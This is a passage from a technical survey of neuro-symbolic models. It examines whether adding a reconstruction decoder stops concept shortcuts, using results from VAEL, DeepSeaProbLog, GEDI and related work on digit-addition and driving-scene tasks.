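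Even then, z can mean different things for different digits. Szabó and colleagues proved that a model can, for example, measure the viewing angle clockwise for one type of car and counterclockwise for another, and still reproduce the data perfectly. This violates the assumption behind Proposition 6, but it doesn't make merging possible again. If each value of z is as likely for one digit as for any other, the decoder cannot use z to determine whether a "4" is a 2 or a 5.

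### Testing a trained model

Several tests can reveal a bypass without concept annotations. The simplest is to change c, hold z fixed and look at the decoded image. The digit should change and the handwriting should stay roughly the same. If the image doesn't change, the decoder isn't using c.

The reverse test is better at finding merged concepts. It holds the symbol at "4" and decodes it with the z of many different images. If the results include both 2s and 5s, z is carrying part of the digit's identity. Replacing the probabilities with the single most likely symbol tests for leakage through soft concepts. A large increase in reconstruction error means the decoder depended on more than the symbol.

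The training labels can also be used to test for leaks, by training a new network to predict the sum from only the style variables z of both digits. If z contains only style, and style is unrelated to the digits, the network should do no better than always guessing the most common sum. In MNIST-EvenOdd that sum is 10, and guessing it is right 50 percent of the time if all training pairs are equally common. If the network does much better than that, z contains information about the digits. A small improvement is harder to interpret, because handwriting style is not quite independent of the digit. For example, a 1 is narrower than a 0, whoever writes it.

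## Neuro-symbolic models that generate their inputs

A decoder used only to compute a reconstruction penalty is no longer needed after training, but some neuro-symbolic models keep it to generate new inputs. *VAEL* (Misino, Marra and Sansone, 2022) combines a variational autoencoder with a logic program. The model can predict the sum of two handwritten digits or draw a pair of digits with a requested sum. Replacing the addition rule with multiplication lets the same network draw pairs with a requested product. In a model like this, wrong concepts can lead to wrong pictures as well as wrong labels.

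### From image to digits and back

Each input to VAEL is an image of two digits, 28 pixels high and 56 wide, and the label is the sum of the digits. The encoder turns the image into eight continuous style variables, z, and fifteen continuous symbolic variables, z_sym. A small network then converts the symbolic variables into concepts, represented by 20 probabilities, ten for the possible values of the left digit and ten for those of the right.

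These probabilities enter a program in ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language that DeepProbLog extends. A ProbLog program contains facts, each with a probability of being true, and rules that derive further statements from them. Here, one fact is "the left digit is 3", and the rule adds the two digits. A possible world is one choice of value for each position, together with everything that follows from it. There are 100 possible worlds, and the probability of each is the product of its two digit probabilities. If the left digit is a 3 with probability 0.9 and the right digit is a 2 with probability 0.8, the world (3,2) has probability 0.72. The program computes the probability of each sum from these probabilities, as DeepProbLog does.

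To rebuild the image, VAEL samples one world ω from these probabilities, using the Gumbel-softmax approximation over all 100 worlds. The decoder receives 20 numbers that mark the two sampled digits, plus the eight style variables, but not z_sym, which could carry far more information than two digits.

Training maximizes

w_R E[log p(x|z,ω)] + w_Q E[log p(y|z_sym)] − w_K KL(q(z,z_sym|x) ‖ p(z,z_sym)).

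The w_R term measures reconstruction. The decoder outputs a Laplace distribution for each pixel, so this term depends on the absolute difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The w_Q term is the log-probability of the correct sum, as in DeepProbLog. The KL term keeps the distributions of all 23 variables close to standard normal distributions. When all three weights equal 1, the expression is a lower bound on the joint log-probability of the image and its label.

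For the digits, Misino and colleagues chose w_R = 0.1, w_Q = 1 and w_K = 0.00001. Such a small w_K leaves the style variables z almost unrestricted. Storing a digit's identity in z adds at least 2.30 nats to the KL divergence, but only 0.000023 to the loss. The largest w_K they tried on this dataset was 0.001, so the loss barely penalized any of their digit models for storing the digits in z.

### Results on digits and on a grid

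The digit dataset has 64,400 images. A second dataset, Mario, has 6,720 images, each showing a video game character on a 3-by-3 grid before and after it moves one step. The label is the direction of the move, and the concepts are the character's two positions. For comparison, Misino and colleagues trained CCVAE, a variational autoencoder that ties part of its latent code to the label but has no logic program.

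They also measured what they call generative accuracy. The model generates an image and a label together, and a separate classifier reads each half of the image. The pair counts as correct if the two readings are consistent with the label.

| Dataset | Model | Reconstruction error | Label accuracy | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | CCVAE | 1,549 | 52.8% | 51.4% |
| Two digits | VAEL | 1,542 | 84.8% | 79.2% |
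| Mario | CCVAE | 43,461 | 100% | 0% |
| Mario | VAEL | 42,734 | 97.7% | 81.4% |

On Mario, CCVAE reconstructs the background but leaves out the character. Its reconstruction error is still less than 2 percent higher than VAEL's, because the character covers so few pixels. A model can therefore have a low reconstruction error even when it leaves out the only thing the rules are about. VAEL draws the character, but not reliably, and its generative accuracy has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across trials.

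Generative accuracy also gives some evidence about whether the decoder uses the concepts. When VAEL generates an image, it samples the style variables z independently of the world. If the decoder took the digits from z alone, the sum in the image would match the generated label only by chance, about 6.7 percent of the time for equally common digits. VAEL's measured accuracy is 79.2 percent. Even perfect images would score only about 94 percent, because the separate classifier identifies 97 percent of single digits correctly. So the decoder relies on the symbols for most of its images, despite the weak restriction on z.

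Generative accuracy cannot detect a permuting shortcut. Suppose a model encodes an image of 3 and 2 as (1,4), and an image of 1 and 4 as (3,2). When it generates from the world (1,4), it outputs the label 5 and an image of 3 and 2. The classifier recognizes the digits as 3 and 2, which sum to 5, so the output is scored as correct. Label accuracy cannot detect the shortcut either, and Misino and colleagues did not report how often the individual digits were right.

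VAEL does much better than CCVAE on digits mostly because it is given the rule of addition, while CCVAE has to learn from examples that 3 and 2 have the same sum as 1 and 4. With only ten images of each digit pair, or 1,000 in total, VAEL reached a label accuracy of 44.5 percent and a generative accuracy of 41.5 percent. CCVAE reached 12.1 and 28.4 percent with ten times as many images. In a simpler version of the task with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, CCVAE needed around 2,500 images per pair to match VAEL's results with ten.

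These published comparisons don't show whether generating the image helped VAEL predict sums, because they don't include a model with the same program and encoder but no decoder, which amounts to DeepProbLog.

### Drawing under a new program

To generate an image on request, VAEL draws z and z_sym from the bell curves and converts z_sym into digit probabilities. ProbLog then sets the probability of every world that violates the request to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. VAEL draws one of the remaining worlds and decodes it into an image.

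The request can involve a rule that was not used in training. Suppose the new program multiplies the digits and the user asks for a product of 12. Only the digit pairs (2,6), (3,4), (4,3) and (6,2) remain. If their original probabilities were 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.04, they become 1/8, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The decoder needs no further training, because it receives two digits and a style regardless of the program.

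Misino and colleagues generated digit pairs in this way for multiplication, subtraction and powers. For the grid, they wrote programs that find a shortest path by always going up first or always going right first. Given a starting image, VAEL generated images of the successive positions along the path with the same background.

A new program can reveal wrong names that addition hides. For a requested product of 6, the model that exchanges (3,2) and (1,4) may select the world (3,2), and the decoder then draws a 1 and a 4, whose product is 4. A model that always reverses left and right passes every test of multiplication but fails at subtraction, because for a requested difference of 1 it can select (3,2) and draw a 2 followed by a 3. Measuring generative accuracy under several new programs would therefore test the concepts well. However, Misino and colleagues showed only example images for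 the new programs. Those images fit the requests but cannot show how often the model fails.

### One hundred labelled pairs

Misino and colleagues knew that a model trained on sums might switch (3,2) and (2,3), which would give wrong results for subtraction and powers. To prevent this, they labelled both digits in 100 training images, one for each possible pair, and added a loss term for predicting them. They describe the labels as an agreement between the model and the human about what the symbols mean. They introduce the labels for the experiments with new programs, so it is unclear whether the models in the table of results were also trained with them.

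The labels do much more than distinguish the left digit from the right. VAEL's encoder reads the two digits together, so without labels, an enormous number of wrong maps could still give correct sums and perfect reconstruction. But Misino and colleagues labelled every pair of digits, which in theory excludes every merging and permuting shortcut and leaves none for reconstruction to exclude. Reconstruction might still help the encoder apply the labels to handwriting unlike that in the 100 labelled images, but the experiments do not test this.

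The VAEL paper mentions no labels for the character's position in Mario. Whether the moves determine the positions depends on whether the network that extracts them reads the two frames separately or together. If one network reads each frame separately, the moves alone determine all nine positions. For example, a character in the left column can move right twice, so the position that the network outputs must also allow two moves to the right, which puts it in the left column too. The same argument works for the other columns and for the rows. If the network reads both frames together, it can permute the six possible pairs of positions within each direction and still allow perfect reconstruction, so there are (6!)⁴ optima, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹. VAEL's Mario decoder takes nine position values, enough for one frame, which suggests that the model handles the frames separately.

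### Reconstruction as a condition in the program

In VAEL, the decoder lies outside the logic program. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (De Smet, Marra and colleagues, 2023) puts the decoder inside the program. It introduces DeepSeaProbLog, which extends DeepProbLog with continuous random variables, so a program can refer to style variables and generated images as well as digits.

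The example uses two images and the difference between their digits, such as images of a 6 and a 3 with the label 3. A classifier reads each digit, and an encoder produces style variables for each image. A decoder then redraws each image from its digit and style variables. The program counts a training example as explained if the difference between the digits equals the label, the style variables fit a standard normal distribution, and each drawing matches its original.

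A match between images is a matter of degree. De Smet and colleagues define its probability as

s(x,x̂) = exp(−average over all pixels of |x − x̂|),

where x̂ is the drawing. Two identical images match with probability 1. Leaving out the condition on the bell curve, the probability that training maximizes is

Σ_{d₁−d₂=y} p(d₁|x₁) p(d₂|x₂) E[s(x₁,x̂₁) s(x₂,x̂₂)],

where the decoder draws x̂₁ from the digit d₁ and x̂₂ from d₂.

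VAEL adds separate scores for the label and the image, whereas in DeepSeaProbLog the same pair of digits has to account for both. For images of a 6 and a 3, the pair (5,2) also has the right difference, but it contributes less to the sum if the decoder draws a 5 and a 2.

The effect is likely to be small, however, because s averages over the pixels. MNIST images are mostly black, with an average brightness of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a decoder that always draws a black square achieves a match of about exp(−0.13), or 0.88. A perfect copy improves the log-probability by only 0.13 per image over the black square, and replacing a plausible wrong digit with the right one may improve it by less. VAEL instead sums the differences over all 1,568 pixels and multiplies the total by 0.1, which gives the image far more influence relative to the label.

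De Smet and colleagues first trained the classifier on 256 labelled digits "to avoid degenerate solutions", but they don't describe these solutions or report what happened without the labels. In theory, the labels should be unnecessary. The classifier reads each image separately, and it can produce a difference of 9 only by reading the 9 as 9 and the 0 as 0. Every other digit is then determined by its difference from 0. With 30,000 random training pairs, all of these combinations should occur many times, so the differences alone leave a single deterministic optimum.

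The need for starter labels therefore suggests a problem with optimization. Early in training, the classifier's digit predictions are unreliable, and the decoder can reduce its error by using the style variables instead. The decoder may then do little to help a classifier out of a poor solution. Training on the starter labels took one pass in batches of four, or 64 updates, compared with about 60,000 in the joint training that followed. If such a short start determines whether the model reaches a good or a degenerate solution, the rule and the reconstruction term together are a poor guide for an untrained classifier. The labels also fixed which class stood for which digit before the decoder could adapt to a different assignment.

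Once the model is trained, a user can request images by writing a query. For a difference of 5, the program finds the five digit pairs from (5,0) to (9,4) and draws each one. It can also complete a subtraction. Given an image of a 3 on the right and a difference of 5, it infers that the left digit is 8 and draws an 8 using the 3's style variables. The published examples preserve the handwriting well, but De Smet and colleagues report no digit accuracy or reconstruction error for this experiment.

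### Three images without a sum label

*Learning Symbolic Representations Through Joint GEnerative and DIscriminative Training* (Sansone and Manhaeve, 2023) studies a version of addition that gives the network even less information. Each example consists of three images, such as a 3, a 5 and an 8, with no label for the sum. The only supervision is the rule that the third digit is the sum of the first two, and the network can satisfy it by reading every image as a 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. DeepProbLog learned this solution, which gives a digit accuracy of 10 percent.

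The training examples come from all pairs of digits whose sum is at most 9, and one classifier α reads every image. When all these sums occur in training, the only deterministic optima are the correct map and the map that sends every digit to 0. This is because 0 + 0 = 0 implies α(0) = 0, and adding 1 repeatedly gives α(d) = d × α(1) for every other digit. Since α(9) cannot exceed 9, α(1) must be 0 or 1. No optimum permutes the digits, so anything that prevents the collapse to 0 is enough to identify them.

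Sansone and Manhaeve's remedy, GEDI, trains one network as a classifier and a generative model at the same time. It has no decoder. For an image x, the network computes a score f_y(x) for each digit y. The classifier converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way. In the 2023 version, a separate output of the same encoder defines how likely the image itself is. Sansone and Manhaeve (2024), in *Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based Models*, instead derived this probability from the classifier's own scores:

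p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)/τ) / Γ,

where τ is a temperature and Γ makes the total probability 1. Training raises p(x) for real images and lowers it for images that the model generates. To generate an image, the procedure starts from noise or an earlier sample and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases p(x), with a little random noise at each step.

Sansone and Manhaeve proved that the 2024 version can learn to generate digits without learning to tell them apart. If the score for "0" is far above the other nine scores for every image, the classifier always answers 0, and p(x) depends almost entirely on f_0(x). But f_0 can still be higher for real digits than for other images, and a flexible enough network can make p(x) match the data exactly. A decoder that received only the symbol "0" could not reconstruct the images exactly, because it would have to rebuild different images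 from the same symbol.

Instead, a term that favors using all ten digits equally often prevents the collapse. In the 2024 addition experiment, this term is the entropy of the classifier's average prediction over a batch. It is 0 if the classifier labels every image "0" with certainty, and reaches its maximum of 2.30 nats if the average prediction gives all ten digits equal probability. The true digits are slightly unbalanced in this task, with 0 making up 12.7 percent of the images and 9 only 7.3 percent, but correct predictions still come within about 0.015 nats of the maximum. For rare concepts, such as unusual traffic situations, the same term could push the classifier towards wrong answers. Sansone and Manhaeve acknowledge that their method assumes known class frequencies.

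The table gives the two scores reported for the digits, accuracy followed by normalized mutual information (NMI). Accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if it names the right digit. NMI ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted groups match the true ones, whatever their names. The 2023 results are averages over five runs, and the 2024 results are medians.

| Training examples | Addition rule only | GEDI only (2024) | GEDI and rule (2023) | GEDI and rule (2024) |
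|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10%, 0.00 | 8%, 0.22 | 25%, 0.41 | 42%, 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 10%, 0.00 | 9%, 0.29 | 52%, 0.86 | 96%, 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 10%, 0.00 | 11%, 0.44 | 98%, 0.97 | 97%, 0.93 |

Without the rule, GEDI finds groups that partly match the digits but has no way to name them, so its accuracy stays near chance. The rule provides the names and also improves the groups. With 1,000 examples, the 2023 version had an NMI of 0.86 but an accuracy of only 52 percent, with a standard deviation of 26 points. In some runs, it apparently separated the digits well but gave many of them the wrong names. Reporting both scores helps distinguish this error from merging digits, which accuracy alone would not do.

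These results on digits are probably due mostly to the balancing term and the rule, and it is doubtful that generating images contributed much. The addition experiments do not include a model with the rule and the balancing term but without the generative term. In the 2024 experiments on photographs, which used no logic, removing the generative term hardly changed the NMI. It went from 0.25 to 0.27 on house numbers and from 0.44 to 0.45 on the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.87 on CIFAR-100. A purely generative model scored 0.00 on all three. The generative term did improve the generated images, and it raised the NMI from 0.83 to 1.00 on a toy dataset of two circles.

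### Dictionaries and slots

Later models changed what the decoder receives. *Generating by Understanding* (Peng, Zha and colleagues, 2023) introduced AbdGen, which has a dictionary containing a learned vector for every symbol value. The model replaces the encoder's output vector with the nearest dictionary entry, then passes that entry to the decoder with a separate style vector. If two images have the same nearest entry, the decoder's inputs for them differ only in the style vector. A further loss is meant to keep symbol information out of the style vector.

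AbdGen also gets its training signal differently, from a search for symbol values that satisfy the rules. The encoder then learns to predict those values as if they were labels. The rules need not be differentiable, and the system can learn missing rules from positive and negative examples. But wrong values can also satisfy the rules, and if the search selects them, the encoder learns a shortcut. Peng and colleagues provide true symbol values for a very small proportion of the data and use them to train a network that proposes promising candidates for the search.

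Peng and colleagues criticize VAEL for assuming that enough individual images have labels. This is fair if they mean labels for the sums, because every VAEL training image has one, but VAEL used only 100 digit labels. *Pre-Training Meta-Rule Selection Policy for Visual Generative Abductive Learning* (2025) builds on AbdGen's generator and also assumes symbol labels for a very small subset of images.

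*Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) describes a model that divides a scene into slots, which are vectors that each represent one possible object. The logic program computes the label from the objects' classes, but the image generator uses only the slot vectors and the probability that each slot contains an object. If the model assigned the same class to 2s and 5s, their slot vectors could still differ, and the generator could draw both digits correctly. Good reconstruction in such a model shows that the slots contain enough information to draw the objects, but the model may still give different kinds of object the same class.

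### Decoders, labels and measurements

The three models with handwritten digits differ in all the respects that matter for judging the role of reconstruction.

| Model | Source of the image | Concept labels | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAEL | One decoder, from both digits and shared style variables | 100 images, one for each pair | Reconstruction error, accuracy of the sum, agreement between drawn digits and generated sum |
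| DeepSeaProbLog autoencoder | One decoder for each digit in turn, from that digit and its style | 256 digits | Example images only |
| GEDI | No decoder; the network scores how likely each image is | None | Digit accuracy and NMI |

DeepSeaProbLog has the safer decoder because it cannot use one digit's symbol to interpret the other. VAEL's decoder can, so shortcuts that permute digit pairs, such as swapping (3,2) and (1,4), remain possible even with perfect reconstruction and training on all 100 pairs. In theory, only the digit labels rule them out. Both models pass style variables to the decoder, and both used concept labels that could have determined which symbol stands for which digit without reconstruction.

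Only Sansone and Manhaeve measured the concepts directly, and their model does not reconstruct its inputs. The published results for VAEL and the DeepSeaProbLog autoencoder don't show how many digits the models classified correctly or whether the decoder affected that number. MNIST labels every image with its digit, so training each model with and without its decoder and counting the correct digits would have easily answered both questions.

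## Measured effects on label accuracy and concept quality

Marconato and colleagues trained three ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors (DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks) with and without a decoder on MNIST-EvenOdd, the biased addition task with 16 digit pairs. Adding only the reconstruction penalty did not improve the concepts of any of the three, and it lowered label accuracy for two.

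### The 2023 experiment

All the models process each digit separately with the same small convolutional network, and the results are averages over ten runs. The published scores for labels and concepts are F1 scores averaged over all classes, given here in percent. For one class, such as the digit 4, F1 is the harmonic mean of the proportion of 4s that the model correctly identifies and the proportion of its "4" predictions that are correct.

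The team also tried two other remedies, each with and without the decoder. One was an entropy term that rewards the model for using all ten symbols equally often. The other was concept labels for the digits 4 and 9, which in theory make the correct map the only optimum even without a decoder.

| Model | Other added losses | Label F1 without decoder | Label F1 with decoder | Concept F1 without decoder | Concept F1 with decoder |
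|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | None | 85.1 | 79.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepProbLog | Entropy | 98.1 | 75.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepProbLog | Concept labels | 84.9 | 84.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| DeepProbLog | Both | 91.9 | 95.4 | 88.0 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | None | 99.3 | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | Entropy | 99.4 | 99.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | Concept labels | 99.3 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 61.5 |
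| Semantic Loss | Both | 99.4 | 99.5 | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | None | 98.1 | 76.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Entropy | 81.9 | 97.9 | 53.9 | 38.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Concept labels | 98.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Both | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

When no other losses were added, the decoder lowered the label F1 of Logic Tensor Networks by 22 points, far more than the variation between runs. DeepProbLog's label F1 fell by only 5 points, and its runs without the decoder had a standard deviation of 4.6. With ten runs in each group, that difference is still more than three standard errors.

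Drops this large mean that the models consistently got some sums wrong, rather than just misreading a few badly written digits. A model that always answers 10 for 0 + 6 but gets the other seven sums right has a label F1 of 85 percent. If it also always answers 12 for 2 + 8, its F1 falls to 74 percent.

The decoder helped most when the model also had concept labels. It raised the Semantic Loss's concept F1 from 21.5 to 61.5. With both other remedies in place, it raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 88.0 to 96.2 and its label F1 from 91.9 to 95.4. In theory, the labels for 4 and 9 already rule out every wrong map as an optimum, so the decoder must have helped training reach the right one.

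Concept labels alone had no effect on Logic Tensor Networks, with or without the decoder, but this is weak evidence about the combination. The team found that the labels disrupted training, so it cut their weight to 0.01, a tenth of the smallest weight in its usual search.

When the entropy term was also used, adding the decoder raised the label F1 of Logic Tensor Networks by 16 points but lowered concept F1 by almost as much. In the run with the best label score, the model classified all the odd digits correctly and used a shortcut for the even ones. With the decoder, the model seems to have moved from fitting the labels poorly with many digits correct to fitting them well with fewer correct. The concept scores varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

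### Telling merged digits from renamed ones

A concept F1 near zero is not enough to conclude that the decoder failed, because the swap d → d + 5 (mod 10) would also score 0. Any shortcut for the even digits in this task gets all five of them wrong, and the same holds for the odd digits. Of the 36 maps that fit every label, 25 get no digits right, 10 get half right, and 1 gets them all right.

Two other scores can tell merging from renaming. The collapse score is

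1 − p/m,

where m is the number of different concept values in the test data and p is the number of different values that the model predicts. A model that uses three symbols for ten digits has a collapse score of 0.7. Matched F1 is the F1 score after Hungarian matching has renamed the model's symbols.

The table gives these scores for four of the 36 maps, assuming all 16 pairs are equally common. All four maps have a label F1 of 100 percent.

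| Map | Concept F1 | Collapse | Matched F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Swap | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Map that merges 0 and 8 | 50 | 0.1 | 88 |
| Map with three symbols | 0 | 0.7 | 17 |

The last map assigns "3" to 0, 1, 5 and 6, "5" to 2, 3, 7 and 8, and "7" to 4 and 9. Under this map, 0 + 6 becomes 3 + 3 and 4 + 8 becomes 7 + 5, and the other six sums are also correct. No map with fewer than three symbols can fit the training labels. When Marconato and colleagues trained without any of the added losses, the DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks runs with the best label scores used only three symbols.

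The swap and the three-symbol map have the same concept F1, although only the three-symbol map merges digits. The 2023 table therefore cannot show whether reconstruction prevented merging.

### A repeat with the collapse score

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested the same remedies on the same task and measured collapse as well as concept F1. Each cell below gives the collapse score without the decoder, then with it.

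| Other added losses | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.68, 0.70 | 0.79, 0.70 |
| Entropy | 0.70, 0.63 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.08, 0.21 |
| Concept labels | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.47 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| Both | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.04 |

With reconstruction as the only remedy, all three predictors had a collapse score of 0.70, which corresponds to using three symbols for ten digits. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss merged about as many digits as they had without a decoder. So their low concept scores did not come from simple permutations of the digits, which renaming the symbols could repair.

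The joint decoder's loophole cannot explain this much merging, because the two merging maps it allows each use nine symbols and have a collapse score of only 0.1.

The repeat also helps show which gains and losses in the 2023 table are reliable. The Semantic Loss with concept labels improved again, with concept F1 rising from 22 to 46 percent and collapse falling. DeepProbLog with both other remedies gained only 2 points, from 96 to 98, so the decoder may not reliably add the 8 points seen in 2023. The average concept F1 of Logic Tensor Networks with entropy, which fell in 2023, rose this time from 55 to 61 percent. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the earlier fall is weak evidence that the decoder harms them.

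### Why the decoder did not prevent merging

Since the correct map minimizes both losses, the lost label accuracy is a cost of training, and a better training procedure might avoid it.

The three-symbol map should have a high reconstruction loss, because it gives the 16 training pairs only six different codes and leaves a decoder with an average uncertainty of 1.04 nats about which pair to draw. A model can end up with such a map only if training stops short of the optimum or the decoder receives information about the digits from something other than the symbols.

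Marconato and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction penalty interfered with the label objective in DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Their confusion matrices, which count how often a model assigns each symbol to each digit, show that both models learn suboptimal shortcuts when reconstruction is the only added loss. Interference is plausible because both losses change the same encoder. Early in training, the decoder reconstructs images poorly whatever symbols it receives, so its error carries little information about which digits to separate. By the time the decoder improves, the encoder may already be giving different digits the same symbol.

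Adding the decoder lowered DeepProbLog's label F1 by 23 points when the model also had the entropy term, but raised that of Logic Tensor Networks by 16 points in the same situation, so the two losses don't simply conflict. The extra loss seems to change which imperfect solution training reaches, for better or worse. Measuring how often the gradients of the two losses conflict would test this, but the published results contain only final scores.

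As Marconato and colleagues suggest, the Semantic Loss probably kept its label accuracy because its separate label network can adapt if the decoder changes the extractor's raw scores. They suspect that this flexibility also made the remedies less effective at improving the concepts. If the label network can work around bad concepts, label accuracy depends less on improving them.

The tuning procedure may also have contributed. It favored the settings with the most accurate labels, so it could have rejected a setting that separated the digits but lowered label accuracy by a few points. For the same reason, it cannot have caused the fall in label accuracy. The range of weights in the search also matters, because summing the error over the image's 1,568 pixels instead of averaging it makes the penalty 1,568 times as large, while the weights differed by a factor of at most 100.

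The second possibility, that the decoder gets the digits from elsewhere, fits the Semantic Loss best. Its label training succeeded, but its collapse score stayed at 0.70. If the style variables identified the digits, nothing in training would push the model to use more than three symbols.

The reconstruction errors would help decide between the two explanations, but neither results table includes them. If a model with three symbols drew the digits accurately, the style variables would be the more likely explanation, while drawings that blur or confuse the merged digits would suggest incomplete training.

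### Ten labelled images instead of a decoder

Andolfi and Giunchiglia ran these tests to compare other remedies with their own method, which assigns each image to the nearest prototype. They labelled ten images, one of each digit. The prototype versions of DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks then reached concept F1 scores of 96, 98 and 95 percent, with no collapse.

Combining reconstruction, entropy and concept labels gave 98, 35 and 95 percent. This is about as good for two of the three predictors, but it required far more labels, because Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training set. Half of the 16 training pairs contain one of these digits, so a training set of the original size, 6,720 pairs, would need about 3,360 labels. The decoder also made little difference, since the same combination without it gave 96, 31 and 98 percent.

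Prototypes do more than add labels. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained ordinary networks, without prototypes, on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies, concept F1 reached only 55 percent for DeepProbLog, 42 percent for the Semantic Loss and 39 percent for Logic Tensor Networks.

The comparison is less conclusive about reconstruction, because the prototype models had a label for every digit while the models with decoders had labels for only two. No experiment gave a model with a decoder the same ten labelled images, so reconstruction might still work well with them. Prototypes also depend on having an example of every concept. On a task with colored shapes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 94 to 42 percent when two concepts had no labelled examples.

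Training on a second task can also work better than adding a decoder, and it needs no concept labels. Marconato and colleagues trained the three predictors on the digit pairs (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3). Concept F1 was 0 for all three when only the sums were given as labels. With both sums and products, it was 99.8 percent for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss and 98.3 percent for Logic Tensor Networks. But many applications have no suitable second task, and the survey by Marconato and colleagues still describes finding effective remedies with low annotation costs as an open problem.

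### Learning the rules as well

Bortolotti and colleagues tested reconstruction in models that learn both the rules and the concepts. In their main task, the label is the parity of the sum of two digits, and the training set contains all 100 digit pairs. They measured concept quality with matched F1, because when the rules are also learned, nothing fixes in advance which concept stands for which digit. To score the learned rules, they converted the true digits to their matched concepts, fed these to the model's rule layer and checked the resulting labels.

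| Model | Rules | Label F1 | Matched concept F1 | Collapse | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 99 | 43 | 0.36 | – |
| DeepProbLog variant | Learned | 99 | 7 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 94 | 7 | 0.80 | 52 |
| Concept bottleneck model | Learned | 90 | 9 | 0.66 | 54 |
| Self-explaining network with decoder | Learned | 99 | 49 | 0.01 | 53 |

The figures for Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its rules as a table, match those expected from a model that uses one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones. Using two symbols for ten digits gives a collapse score of 0.8. Matching can pair each symbol with only one digit, for which the model has 100 percent recall but only 20 percent precision. The F1 is therefore 33 percent for each of the two matched digits and zero for the other eight, an average of 7 percent.

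The self-explaining network was the only model in the table with a decoder, and it hardly collapsed. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to the network's more flexible label layer, so the result is not clear evidence that reconstruction helped. The network's matched F1 of 49 percent shows that its symbols did not correspond cleanly to digits. The collapse score counts only how many symbols a model uses, so a model that gave every image a random symbol would also score 0.

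Adding a decoder to the concept bottleneck model and the DeepProbLog variant did not improve the concepts or the rules, whether none, some or all of the ten digits had concept labels. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to give altered copies of an image similar concepts, reduced collapse but did not noticeably improve the concepts or rules either.

In theory, reconstruction should work better here than with fixed rules. The models process each digit separately and are trained on every pair, so a decoder that cannot get the digits from the style variables can redraw all the pairs only if every digit has its own symbol. The symbols may have the wrong names, but the rule layer can adapt to those names, and matched F1 does not depend on them. A model that minimized both losses would therefore have perfect concept and rule scores.

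The decoder had little chance to produce this result because Bortolotti and colleagues set the weight of the reconstruction penalty to 0.01, compared with 1 for the concept labels. Merging the even digits into one group and the odd digits into another leaves log 5, or 1.61 nats, of uncertainty about each digit. With a weight of 0.01, that could add as little as 0.03 to the loss for each pair of digits.

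## Scenes that are hard to reconstruct

The measurements in the previous section come from handwritten digits. Each digit fills half of its image, and the image contains nothing else. In a street photograph, the objects that matter may be tiny, and most of the image is irrelevant to the label.

### The driving task BDD-OIA

*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a driving task built from 22,924 short clips of real traffic. The clips show only busy scenes, with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Annotators marked which of four actions were possible (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 reasons applied. Neuro-symbolic models treat the reasons as yes-or-no concepts and infer the actions from them. For example, a left turn needs a reason in its favor,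 such as a green light for that direction, and no obstacle or solid line on the left.

Models merge concepts heavily on this task. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone, and it reached a label F1 of 71.4 percent but a concept F1 of only 39.4 percent. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Reconstruction should penalize this error, but the study reports no result for it on BDD-OIA. It does report results for two other remedies. The entropy term raised concept F1 to 48.1 percent, and concept labels raised it to 60.5 percent.

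Even a perfect decoder would leave most of the problem unsolved. Marconato and colleagues count the deterministic optima by treating the concepts for going or stopping, turning left and turning right as three groups. Their formula gives about 10⁹⁰³ optima. If every combination of concepts needed its own code, the factorial formula would reduce this to about 10⁷³⁰, but only if training included every combination. The three groups allow about 1.2 million combinations, and the 16,000 training frames can contain at most 1.4 percent of them. Proposition 6 does not constrain the rest.

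### How little a pedestrian weighs

*Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) gives the frame size as 1,280 by 720 pixels, or 921,600 in total. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 1,000 pixels, about 0.1 percent of the frame.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the pedestrian differs from the road behind by 0.3. A decoder that paints road in place of the pedestrian adds

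0.3² × 1,000 / 921,600 ≈ 0.0001

to the mean squared error. An error of 0.01 in the brightness of every pixel adds the same amount, and hardly anyone would notice it. A larger weight η on the reconstruction penalty doesn't change this comparison, because it multiplies both errors equally.

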